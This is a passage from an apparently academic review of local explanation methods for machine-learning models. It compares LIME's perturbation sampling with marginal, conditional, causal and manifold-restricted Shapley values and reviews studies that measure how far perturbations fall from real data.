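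### Karimi's diagnosis of LIME

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explaining an AI system is a causal task even when it isn't described as one, and applies this to LIME in a short appendix. Karimi treats LIME's surrogate as an estimate of a structural equation, $Y \approx \sum_i w_i X_i$, that holds near one input. Unlike an ordinary regression, a structural equation is supposed to stay true when someone intervenes to set the variables on the right. LIME estimates it by perturbing each input independently, which ignores the causal graph that generates real inputs and so puts many perturbed points off the manifold. Karimi concludes that LIME's attributions often fail under covariate shift because the surrogate has captured the model's arbitrary behaviour at those points instead of the true causal mechanism.

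The diagnosis is one paragraph long and isn't supported by data. Its first half agrees with what Garreau and von Luxburg proved about LIME's sampling, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) makes a similar criticism without causal language. A causal graph adds the direction of the dependence between features, such as that years of study make a person older but growing older doesn't give them a degree.

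The argument is weaker when applied to covariate shift. If the bank opens its branch beside the university but keeps its model and reference data, LIME gives any particular applicant the same attributions as before, apart from random error, so the shift cannot have distorted them. But a 24-year-old with a doctorate may now apply, and the model's untested output for that person becomes the bank's decision. An explanation that reflects this output is right about the model, even if the output is arbitrary.

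The argument works better for users who read attributions as claims about the world. Karimi expects causal explanations to last because of the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which says that when circumstances change, typically one mechanism changes and the others stay the same. If more students apply for loans, an extra year of study still adds as much to a salary as it did before. LIME's coefficients lack this stability because new reference data move the bins, which can change the coefficients even when the model and every mechanism in the world stay the same.

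### The sufficiency and necessity theorems

Karimi supports the general thesis with two theorems about structural causal models. Such a model contains observed variables, unobserved background variables with a probability distribution, and an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its direct causes and its own background variable. The theorems concern six questions people ask about AI systems. Two are about the data (what explains their distribution, and which underlying factors generate them), two are about the AI model (how it transforms inputs into outputs, and how its internal mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed for a different input).

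According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone who has the true structural causal model can answer all six questions, provided that the graph has no cycles and no unmeasured variable affects several others. This follows from standard theory, since the model determines the distribution of the data, the result of any intervention, and what would have happened to a particular individual if something had been different.

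The last of these takes three steps, and the bank customer from earlier can illustrate them. Suppose that income follows the equation

$$\text{income} = 300 + 50 \times \text{years of schooling} + U ,$$

where $U$ stands for everything else. The customer has 12 years of schooling and earns 800, while the equation without $U$ gives 900, so this person's $U$ must be −100, perhaps because of the short working week. (Causal theorists call this step abduction.) Next, set schooling to 16 years. Finally, recompute income with the same $U$, which gives $300 + 800 - 100 = 1{,}000$. Four years of study also make the customer 28. To find out whether a degree would get this person the loan, the bank should therefore query its model for a 28-year-old with 16 years of schooling and an income of 1,000. LIME instead draws the ages and incomes of its graduates without regard to their schooling.

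The necessity theorem makes the bolder claim that a rival causal model must answer at least one of the six questions wrongly if it differs from the true model in even one equation or in the distribution of its background variables. Karimi's proof explicitly assumes that the six questions are "separating", meaning that any two different causal models in the class considered give different answers to at least one question. Since the paper defines an accurate answer as the one the true model gives, this assumption already implies that a wrong model fails on some question, and the theorem adds almost nothing.

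Karimi defends the assumption for the best-known hard case, in which several graphs fit the same data equally well. For example, a graph with an arrow from salary to pension can match the records exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. Karimi is right that the six questions distinguish these graphs, because they include questions about interventions. But the assumption can still fail for other pairs of models. In one such pair, the first model's income equation contains an unobserved term $U$ with a standard deviation of 100. The second model replaces it with $100\,U$, where $U$ has a standard deviation of 1. This changes both the equation and the background distribution, but every income, intervention effect and counterfactual stays the same. Only the question about underlying factors could distinguish the two models, and only if the units of an unobserved quantity count as part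 of the answer. This gap is small because an author can exclude such pairs by narrowing the class of models.

A larger difficulty is that "at least one of the six" does not identify which. Most users want an answer to one question, and a causal model that is wrong about the customers may still answer that one correctly. For the question of how a model transforms inputs into outputs, the proof relies on the possibility that a hidden variable influences both $X$ and $Y$ and so distorts the relation between them. That can happen if $Y$ is repayment, but not if $Y$ is the output of a program that anyone can query, because the user sets $X$ and reads off $Y$. Karimi assigns questions about a model's internals to a causal model of the program, separate from the causal model of the world, but the theorems refer to a single true model.

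Karimi moderates the claim when discussing the paper's limits. Karimi presents the true causal model as an ideal, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but others approximate. The true model is hard to find because hidden common causes can mislead the search, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of variables, and observation alone often leaves the direction of some causal arrows undetermined. Karimi also accepts that correlation-based explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, and that the causal knowledge required depends on what the user wants to do.

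### The inputs of a program as causes of its output

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same theory of interventions but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm. The two are normally equal, because a clerk copies the person's details into a form, but the algorithm responds only to the form. In the causal graph of this system, each true feature has an arrow to its own input, every input has an arrow to the output, and no arrow leads from one input to another. If the clerk types a different level of education, the age field stays the same.

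Observing a value and setting it then have different consequences. A bank that learns that a customer pays into a workplace pension has learned something about the customer's salary. A clerk who types a 1 into the pension field has not. Suppose that someone fixes the inputs in a set $T$ at the values $x_T$ and lets the remaining inputs, $\bar T$, vary as they usually do. The expected output is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})\bigr],$$

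where $do$ marks an intervention and $X_{\bar T}$ follows its ordinary distribution, without regard to $x_T$. This is marginal sampling. To compute it, nobody needs to know how education affects age or income. The only causal knowledge it requires is that inputs cause outputs.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and two binary features that are always equal, each being 1 half the time. This is the model from the earlier example that uses salary and ignores the pension. For the input (1, 1), a Shapley value needs the output when only some of the features are known:

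| Known features | Conditional sampling | Marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Salary only | 1 | 1 |
| Pension only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the pension alone is known. Conditional sampling then gives 1, because a customer with this pension must have a salary, while marginal sampling gives 0.5, because the salary comes from a random record. Introducing the pension first therefore adds 0.5 under conditional sampling and nothing under marginal sampling. Introducing it second adds nothing under either. Averaged over the two orders, the pension gets 0.25 and the salary 0.25 under conditional sampling, compared with 0 and 0.5 under marginal sampling. An analyst who sees 0.25 for the pension could easily conclude, wrongly, that the function uses it.

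The pension receives credit because knowing it improves the guess about the output, so it contributes to the conditional game even though the function ignores it. This seems to contradict the rule that Shapley values give nothing to a player who never contributes, but Janzing and colleagues point out that the rule applies to the game, not to the function.

Janzing and colleagues challenge the theory behind SHAP, the software that accompanied Lundberg and Lee's paper. Lundberg and Lee defined their values by conditional sampling and used marginal sampling as an approximation, assuming that features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal sampling gives the right quantity, and that researchers who replace it with better conditional estimates make the explanations worse.

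The pension's zero attribution does depend on an impossible customer. Marginal sampling returns 0.5 for "pension only" because it averages $f(1,1) = 1$ with $f(0,1) = 0$, and no real person has a pension without a salary. Janzing and colleagues do not consider this a problem, since $f(0,1)$ is an output of the technical system like any other. Frye and colleagues reject the method even for someone who only wants to know how the function works. They argue that averaging over spliced records is not a controlled study of a model's dependence on its inputs, because a neural network may behave erratically on such records. Their objection does not apply to a points-based credit score, but for a large network it is hard to tell whether the average includes erratic outputs.

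### Why this defence does not fully cover LIME

Marginal sampling draws all the replaced inputs together from one joint distribution, which preserves the dependence among them, while tabular LIME breaks every dependence. An argument that marginal sampling is right for explaining a function therefore does not by itself justify LIME. Janzing and colleagues stress that an intervention on $X_1$ breaks its dependence on $X_2$ and $X_3$ but leaves the dependence between $X_2$ and $X_3$ intact.

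The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose ten binary features are always equal, each is 1 for half the customers, and the customer being explained has ten ones. Marginal sampling keeps some of the ones and fills the other fields from a single real record, which contains either all ones or all zeros. Half of the results are possible customers, however many fields it replaces. LIME draws ten separate values, which all agree with a probability of 2 in 1,024, so only about ten of 5,000 perturbations are possible customers.

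Drawing features independently lets LIME separate their effects on the black-box model's output, just as researchers in a field trial assign fertiliser and irrigation independently to separate the effects of the two treatments. The limit formula for LIME's coefficients confirms that this works. However, each coefficient describes an average effect in an imaginary population whose features are all unrelated. If features interact in the model, averaging over this population needs a justification, which the interventional argument for independent draws does not provide.

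### Effects that pass through other features

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept the mathematics of Janzing and colleagues but decline to separate the person from the form. They want explanations to account for how features influence one another in the real world. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

which looks like the previous formula, except that the intervention now takes place in the world's causal graph. Setting the season to winter also lowers the temperature, and the model receives both.

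The name "interventional" can therefore be misleading. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, use it for marginal sampling, where changing one feature does not affect the others. Heskes and colleagues call their own version causal Shapley values to distinguish it from marginal sampling.

A causal Shapley value splits into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the output when a feature is set to its actual value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect part is the further change in the output when that distribution shifts in response. Marginal Shapley values contain only the direct part, so they would assign zero to a genetic marker that raises blood pressure if the model's output depended only on blood pressure. Heskes and colleagues consider ignoring such root causes quite unlike how people assign causes.

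To see what this changes, suppose that having a salaried job causes a person to have a workplace pension, but paying into a pension does not give anyone a job. The table gives the Shapley values of salary and pension, in that order, for a customer who has both.

| Sampling | Model uses salary only | Model uses pension only |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
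| Causal | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |

With causal sampling, the pension gets zero attribution in the model that ignores it, because intervening on the pension doesn't change the salary. In the model that uses only the pension, salary gets an attribution of 0.25, all of it indirect, because a job brings a pension, which leads to approval.

Heskes and colleagues make the same comparison for a linear model $f = \beta x_2$ that ignores $x_1$, with both features averaging zero and $x_2$ averaging $\alpha x_1$ for a given $x_1$. Four causal structures can produce these data. $x_1$ may cause $x_2$, as season affects temperature; $x_2$ may cause $x_1$; a hidden cause may affect both; or each may influence the other, as obesity and sleep apnoea do. In all four cases, the marginal value of $x_1$ is zero and its conditional value is $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$. Its causal value is $\tfrac12\alpha\beta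 x_1$ if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or the influence is mutual, and zero in the other two cases, where changing $x_1$ by hand would not change $x_2$.

Their real example is a model that predicts daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 and 6,241. Marginal values explain both predictions in much the same way, mainly by temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. Causal values attribute the predictions to both season and temperature, and the two days get different explanations. Heskes and colleagues leave it to user studies to test whether people find these explanations more useful.

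The method needs only a partial order of the features and, for each group of tied features, a judgement about whether a common cause or mutual influence links them. For the bikes, the researchers placed the long-term trend first, then season, then all the weather variables. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives evidence on how accurate a graph must be for a related method, which is used on biological data. The researchers removed, added and reversed arrows in the graph. Missing and reversed arrows made the attributions worse, while superfluous ones barely affected them. This suggests drawing an arrow when in doubt, at least for methods of that type.

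Causal Shapley values provide only some of the stability under covariate shift that Karimi hopes for. Suppose that season causes temperature and that season, the first feature, has a mean of $\mu_1$ instead of zero. Its causal Shapley value is then $\tfrac12\alpha\beta(x_1 - \mu_1)$. If the population shifts and $\mu_1$ changes, the attribution changes too, even though the model ($\beta$) and the mechanism ($\alpha$) stay the same. Under the principle of independent mechanisms, $\alpha$ should not change when the population shifts, but the attribution also depends on the make-up of the comparison population, even when the causal graph is correct.

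### Interventions restricted to the manifold

Four years after the defence of marginal sampling, two of its authors took part in a compromise. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, still hold that an intervention is the correct way to fix a feature. But they also argue that a model's behaviour on the data manifold should mainly characterise it, which Janzing and colleagues had not required. Their method, ManifoldShap, uses the value function

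$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\bigr],$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region that stands for the data manifold. In practice, a user can draw samples as for an ordinary intervention, discard those outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and average the model's output over the rest. One choice of $\mathcal{Z}$ is the region where the density of the data exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$; another is the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99 per cent.

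Under this restriction, if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $\mathcal{Z}$, their values $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$, whatever the models do elsewhere. Nobody can therefore hide a bias by altering a model's behaviour outside $\mathcal{Z}$. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that their sampling scheme stays as close to the pure intervention as this kind of robustness allows.

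However, a feature the model ignores can again receive credit. Taufiq and colleagues guarantee a zero for such a feature only if $\mathcal{Z}$ is a product set, which means that any permitted value of one feature can go with any permitted value of another. This condition fails when features depend strongly on each other. In the salary-only model, $\mathcal{Z}$ consists of (1, 1) and (0, 0). Once we set the pension to 1 and discard the impossible customers who have no salary, the output is always 1. The pension therefore gets 0.25, just as with conditional sampling.

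The two methods differ when some combinations are rare but possible. Suppose that salary and pension agree for 90 per cent of customers, that each of the two mismatches accounts for 5 per cent, and that both features arise from a common cause. Conditional sampling gives the pension a value of 0.2. With a threshold of 1 per cent, ManifoldShap includes all four combinations and gives the pension 0, which is correct for this function. With a threshold of 10 per cent, both mismatches fall outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and the value rises to 0.25, higher than under conditional sampling.

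The threshold determines how much the attribution reflects the function and how much it reflects the data. As it approaches zero, ManifoldShap approaches the ordinary intervention and loses its robustness. Taufiq and colleagues describe this trade-off and note that the loss of causal accuracy is most evident when the manifold is thin relative to the whole input space. They defend the non-zero credit by arguing that the data cannot distinguish $f$ from a second function that equals $f$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$ and zero outside it. The second function does depend on the ignored feature, because that feature helps to determine whether a point is in $\mathcal{Z}$. Readers who regard a function as defined by all its outputs will not find this convincing, and this is the point on which Taufiq and colleagues disagree with Janzing and colleagues.

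### Ignoring the graph and leaving the manifold are separate faults

Karimi attributes off-manifold samples to ignoring the causal graph. LIME has both faults because it samples features independently. But a sampler can have either fault without the other, so correcting one may not correct the other.

A sampler can follow the causal graph exactly and still leave the manifold. Taufiq and colleagues give an example in which a hidden cause drives two binary features. For instance, being hired by a firm might give a person both a salary and a pension. If someone then sets the pension to 1 by hand, the salary stays as it was, because the correct graph has no arrow from pension to salary. For a person without a job, the result is a pension with no salary, which never occurs in the data if the firm's procedure has no exceptions. The same problem arises when the cause is observed. If the job itself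 is a feature that causes the pension, setting the pension to 1 can produce a person with a pension but no job. An intervention disconnects a variable from its usual causes, so it can easily create combinations that those causes never produce. To stay on the manifold in this example, the sampler would have to treat the pension as a cause of the job, which is wrong.

A sampler can also stay on the manifold without any causal information. The simplest such sampler draws complete records of real customers. The generative model of Frye and colleagues is more flexible. It is a network that learns from the data which values usually accompany the known ones, and it can produce realistic customers without a causal graph. Given a record that contains a pension, it adds a salary. This is a good prediction for a customer who already has a pension, but opening a pension would not give a customer a salary.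 Causality-aware sampling, as in Cinquini and Guidotti's variant of LIME, therefore needs separate checks of whether its samples are realistic and whether its causal graph is correct.

Copying the correlations between features does not guarantee realistic samples. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used five numerical columns of US census records, including age, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses, and generated 5,000 perturbations around each of 250 people. With independent Gaussian noise, 72.86 per cent of the perturbations broke a physical constraint, such as that capital gains cannot be negative. With noise that preserved the covariances between the columns, 73.20 per cent did. This is probably because most people in the records have no capital gains or losses, so symmetric noise makes each of the two columns negative about half the time, and at least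 one of them negative about three times in four. Preventing this requires a lower bound of zero in the sampler, which no adjustment of the correlations provides. Burger's noise differs from LIME's default bins, so the percentages do not apply to LIME itself.

### Matching the sampling to the question

Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference distribution, and that the results are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. Much of the dispute over sampling also arises because researchers don't state which question an explanation should answer. An engineer debugging a program wants to know how a function behaves. An auditor examining past decisions wants to know how that function behaved on the people it was actually applied to. A customer who was refused wants to know what would happen if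 something in their own life changed.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* sorts methods into those that are true to the model and those that are true to the data, and places conditional and causal Shapley values in the second group, as unsuitable for debugging. This fits conditional values, which gave the salary-only and pension-only models identical explanations. But causal values gave the two models different explanations. They therefore depend on the model as well as the data, including the model's outputs for impossible customers, and answer a different question from the methods in either group.

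A Shapley value only partly answers even that question, because it divides up the difference between one prediction and the average. A customer who is considering a degree needs the three-step calculation for one person, as in the income example. That calculation still gives only the bank's decision, not how the customer will fare. If the model relies on pensions but repayment depends on salary, opening a pension may get the customer the loan without making them better able to repay it.

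LIME's default sampling comes closest to answering the engineer's question, because it varies the program's inputs and ignores causal relationships in the world. It does not match marginal sampling exactly.

| Question | Suitable sampling | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does this function compute? | Marginal: fix some inputs and fill the rest together from real records (Janzing and colleagues) | Access to the model and a set of records | The average includes outputs for inputs that never occur |
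| What does it do on real cases? | Conditional (Frye and colleagues), or an intervention restricted to the manifold (Taufiq and colleagues) | An estimate of how the features depend on one another, or of where the manifold lies | Features that the function ignores can receive credit |
| What would happen if the person changed? | Causal: set a feature and let its effects follow (Heskes and colleagues); for one individual, the three-step counterfactual (Karimi) | At least a partial causal order; for an individual, the equations as well | A missing or reversed arrow gives a wrong answer, and the model may be unreliable at the new input |

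## Measurements of the distance between LIME's samples and real data

The mathematical results prove that LIME's coefficients can depend on unrealistic inputs, but they don't show how unrealistic the perturbations are in practice. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, by Rahnama and Boström, measured this for a text classifier and an image classifier from the original LIME paper.

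### Maximum mean discrepancy

They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. If two samples come from the same distribution, any function that turns an input into a number, such as the length of a document, will have a similar average over each sample. The MMD is the largest difference between the two averages over a large class of smooth functions.

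Nobody has to search through the functions, because the largest difference follows from a kernel $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two inputs are. (It is separate from LIME's proximity kernel.) If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the real data, and $z$ and $z'$ are independent perturbations, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z).$$

This adds the average similarity within each of the two groups, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

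The MMD can be computed by hand for the bank whose customers have either both a salary and a pension or neither. If two people have similarity 1 when they match on both features and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is 0.5 between two random customers, 0.25 between two of LIME's equally weighted perturbations, and 0.25 between a customer and a perturbation. The squared MMD is therefore $0.5 + 0.25 - 2 \times 0.25 = 0.25$, and the MMD is 0.5.

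Two samples from the same distribution differ a little by chance, so the two-sample test compares the MMD with a threshold that it would exceed at most, say, 5 per cent of the time if the distributions were the same. If the MMD is above the threshold, the researcher rejects the hypothesis that the distributions are the same.

### The results for text and images

The text model was a support vector machine that used word counts to classify newsgroup posts as atheism or Christianity. For each of 717 test documents, Rahnama and Boström compared $n$ of LIME's perturbations with the $n$ most similar of the 1,079 training documents. They then compared the model's outputs for the two sets.

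| Samples on each side ($n$) | Documents with inputs rejected as equal | Documents with outputs rejected as equal | Mean reported MMD for inputs | The same divided by $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 417 | 239 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 681 | 209 | 1.34 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 710 | 336 | 2.82 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 717 | 515 | 5.56 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 717 | 716 | 24.77 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 717 | 717 | 87.35 | 0.17 |

With two samples on each side, the test rejected equality of the inputs for 58 per cent of documents and equality of the outputs for 33 per cent. With 20 samples, the figures were 100 and 72 per cent.

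Rahnama and Boström call the difference in outputs "label shift", but the term usually means a change in how common each outcome is while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Their 2019 tests involve no true outcomes. One fixed model produces both sets of outputs, so the outputs can differ in distribution only if the inputs do.

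For images, the model was Inception V3, a neural network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Rahnama and Boström sampled 200 photographs and reported results for 188. With 50 or more samples in each set, the test rejected equality for all 188 images, for both inputs and outputs. In the appendix, the test still rejected equality of the inputs for every image with five samples in each set, but for only 86 images with two.

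The results for two samples deserve little weight. Two real documents and two perturbations can form two pairs in only three ways. If all four came from the same distribution, the most extreme of the three pairings would be the actual one a third of the time, so no test based on reshuffling the samples can reach the 5 per cent level. The threshold that Rahnama and Boström quote from Gretton and colleagues is stricter still. For $m$ samples on each side, a kernel between 0 and $K$ and a 5 per cent level, it is

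$$\sqrt{2K/m}\,\bigl(1 + \sqrt{2\ln 20}\bigr) \approx 3.45\sqrt{2K/m}.$$

The MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt{2K}$, so it cannot cross this threshold with fewer than 12 samples on each side. The rejections at 2, 5 and 10 samples must have come from another version of the test.

### Does the mismatch grow with the number of samples?

Rahnama and Boström report that the divergence grows with $n$, but this growth is almost certainly a matter of scaling. The distribution of LIME's perturbations for a given document doesn't depend on how many a user draws, so an estimate of its distance from the real data should converge as $n$ increases. For images, dividing the reported MMD by $n$ gives 0.13 at all seven sample sizes from 5 to 500.

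Some test software multiplies the statistic by the sample size. In the Shogun machine-learning toolbox, Strathmann and De's *QuadraticTimeMMD.cpp* multiplies the squared MMD by $n/2$ when both samples have $n$ members, or by $n$ under an older setting. This suits a test because chance differences in the squared MMD shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and the multiplication keeps them on a constant scale. Rahnama and Boström don't name their software, but if it did the same, the unscaled MMD for images was about 0.36 or 0.51, depending on the factor, compared with a maximum of 1.41 for a Gaussian kernel. Either value would be a substantial mismatch, and it would be no larger with 500 perturbations than with 5.

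For text, the value divided by $n$ falls from 0.28 to 0.17 at large $n$. Here the comparison changes, because the 500 "nearest" documents are almost half the training set.

### A detectable difference and a harmful one

The test's rejection shows that LIME's text samples and the post's neighbours have different distributions, which is true by construction. Every perturbation of a post contains only words from that post, while its neighbours contain others, so the test would reject samples from any method that only deletes words, however natural the shortened texts were. It would also tend to reject real documents drawn at random from the newsgroups, since they differ from the neighbours of any one post. The study did not include this comparison as a control.

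The image comparison makes rejection even easier. Searching ImageNet for true neighbours took too much computation, so Rahnama and Boström compared the altered copies of each photograph with random images of the class that the model predicted for it. Copies of one lion photograph share a pose, background and lighting that other lion photographs lack, so even fifty copies that differed only slightly in brightness would probably fail the test. In a later blog post about the study, Rahnama instead describes using 100 images, an earlier version of Inception and nearest neighbours in an embedding space (a network's internal description of each image), but reports the same rejection counts as the paper, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. True neighbours would be a fairer comparison, though they would still be different photographs.

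Gretton and colleagues show that the smallest difference their test can detect is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. With LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, the test would detect differences far too small to affect an explanation.

A more basic limitation is that the MMD depends only on the inputs. In the salary and pension example, it is 0.5 for every model the bank might use. That includes a points-based score, which LIME describes correctly despite the mismatch, and a model in which the features interact. The definition of the MMD does imply that the model's average outputs on the two samples can differ by at most the MMD times a measure of how rough the model is. A mismatch that would distort the explanation of an erratic model can therefore have little effect on the explanation of a smooth one.

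The test on outputs is more informative because it involves the model, but it can also miss the problem. Suppose the bank's model uses only salary. It approves half of the real customers and half of LIME's perturbations, so the outputs have the same distribution and the test detects no difference. The same is true if the model uses only the pension. Yet LIME attributes the decision entirely to salary in the first case and entirely to the pension in the second, only because the two models treat nonexistent customers differently. Conversely, LIME depends on some shift in outputs, since there would be nothing to explain if deleting words never changed the output.

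### The link with fidelity

Rahnama and Boström did look for harm, by checking whether a larger shift goes with a worse surrogate. For a black-box output $f(x)$ and a surrogate output $g(x)$, they define fidelity as

$$\frac{1}{1 + |f(x) - g(x)|}.$$

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so this score cannot fall below 0.5. A surrogate that always returned 0.5 would score at least 0.67, and two unrelated numbers, each drawn evenly between 0 and 1, would score 0.77 on average. Rahnama and Boström call LIME's fidelity "not much better than random", but on this scale a random result is far above the minimum. (A linear surrogate can also return values outside the range of a probability, and then the score can drop below 0.5. In the census experiment by Burger discussed below, 18 per cent of the outputs of LIME's surrogates on nearby real records were out of range.)

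The negative correlation between shift and fidelity appeared only in some cases. Since the reported MMD rises with the sample size $n$, a correlation across sample sizes would also reflect any other effects of $n$ on the fit. The study therefore gives weak evidence that the shift makes surrogates worse.

Fidelity also depends on where one measures it. Burger fitted logistic surrogates, which are closely related to LIME's, at 50 points near the decision boundary of a small neural network. The mean squared disagreement with the network was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3 per cent of the samples were within that distance, so the overall average mostly reflected the fit further away.

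### Measurements from 2026

The clearest recent figures for tabular data come from Burger, who explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in US census records, using six features, including age, occupation, marital status and family relationship. Burger's detector flags a point as unusual if it is further from the nearest real records than 90 per cent of real records are. It flagged 35.9 per cent of LIME's perturbations and 10.1 per cent of fresh real records, a baseline that the 2019 study lacked.

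Burger also ran LIME's fitting procedure on different samples, drawn from the 150 training records nearest to each person. The table compares the results. The error is the mean squared difference between the surrogate and the model on 50 nearby real records that were not used in the fit.

| Source of the samples | Flagged as unusual | Top feature differs from first row | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
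| Nearby records, drawn whole | 4.2% | – | 0.0064 |
| The same, drawn again | 4.2% | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Nearby records, every column shuffled | 4.8% | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampler | 35.9% | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

LIME's own samples led to a different top feature for nine people in ten and more than doubled the error. This looks like harm, at least for a user interested in real people similar to the one explained, but Burger points out that LIME's sampler differs from the others in several ways. It samples using statistics from the whole training set instead of a local neighbourhood, so its samples are more spread out as well as less realistic, and either difference could worsen the local fit. Burger also turned off binning, so the figures don't apply to LIME's default for tabular data.

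Shuffling the columns was meant to isolate the effect of breaking the dependence between features. It changed the top feature more often than a second draw did but hardly affected the error. This is some evidence, though not strong, that broken dependence does little damage to fidelity. The evidence is limited because the nearest 150 records already resemble one another, so swapping their values produced few odd combinations and raised the share of flagged samples by only 0.6 percentage points.

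Only 0.2 per cent of LIME's samples broke a physical constraint, such as a non-negative age, and 4.5 per cent fell outside the dataset's own limits on age and working hours. Most of the flagged samples therefore described unusual but possible people.

The size of the mismatch depends heavily on the data. The radius and perimeter of breast tumours are almost perfectly correlated, and adding independent noise to them produced unusual points 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for noise that preserved the correlation. Radius and texture have a correlation of about 0.31, and both kinds of noise produced unusual points 7 per cent of the time. The width of the noise also matters. For two artificial features with a correlation of 0.95, doubling the width of independent noise from 0.25 to 0.5 standard deviations raised the share of unusual points from 11 to 38 per cent.

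In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) avoided the problem of comparing one photograph's copies with other photographs by comparing whole collections of images. They made five perturbed copies of each of 10,000 real images, then measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the copies and the real images. FID is computed from the mean and covariance, in each collection, of 2,048 internal features of an Inception V3 network. They also measured LIME-G and their own LILI, two variants of LIME that fill the hidden segments with generated content.

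| Method | Distance from real images (FID) | Saliency score (lower is better) | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.72 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.85 |

The saliency score is better when an explanation picks out a small part of the image that the model still classifies confidently. The ranges cover different settings for the edges of the filled areas. LILI did best on realism and saliency. LIME-G's distance from real images was almost twice LIME's, yet it matched or slightly beat LIME's saliency score. LIME's explanations were the most repeatable. Distance from real images therefore predicts the ranking of these methods poorly.

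Evidence on text models is less direct. *Noiser* (2025), on attribution for large language models, argues that text is especially vulnerable because words are discrete, so even a small substitution can push an input out of distribution. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, say that deleting words has the same effect, but they don't measure the distance. They score explanations by how well the ranking of words agrees with the words that human annotators marked as important, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. One method they tested, LLiMe, uses a language model to paraphrase the text, which yields fluent samples. It scored higher than LIME on hate speech and grammar but lower on sentiment, 0.44 against 0.51. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the lower score to paraphrases that change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single word. LLiMe's hate-speech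 score is weak evidence, because the test set had only 50 texts per task and LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86 per cent of the hate-speech texts, which leaves about seven. The words that annotators mark as important may also differ from the words that matter to the model.

For time series, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports that conventional masking produces samples with a higher MMD from the original sequences than its own method does. The 2026 measurements agree with the 2019 study that perturbations differ from real data, and for tables they also give a usable figure for the size of the difference.

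Larger benchmarks rarely measure this distance. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME and two other methods on 32 datasets with five metrics, none of which checks whether the perturbations are realistic. One of the metrics, selectivity, itself creates unrealistic inputs, because it replaces features with a baseline value in order of their attributed importance and records how the prediction changes. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that an attribution can appear faithful in such a test only because the model degrades on off-manifold inputs. An explanation that depends on the model's off-manifold behaviour may therefore pass, because the test depends on that behaviour too.

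## Simulations in which the right explanation is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the rule that produces the outcomes and can check whether an explanation recovers it. Real data don't come with a correct explanation to check against. In Burger's census experiment, LIME's top feature usually changed when the samples did, but there was no way to tell from the records which top feature was right.

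General quality scores are a poor substitute for this check. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations to test whether established scores would detect the damage. Two scores that reward simple explanations, complexity and sparseness, ranked the damaged versions above the intact ones.

Simulations also let the experimenter set how strongly the features are correlated. Some designs instead use the correlations in real data. *Local MDI+* (2025) computes an artificial outcome from real columns, such as the sum of five columns chosen at random. A good explanation should then score those five above the others.

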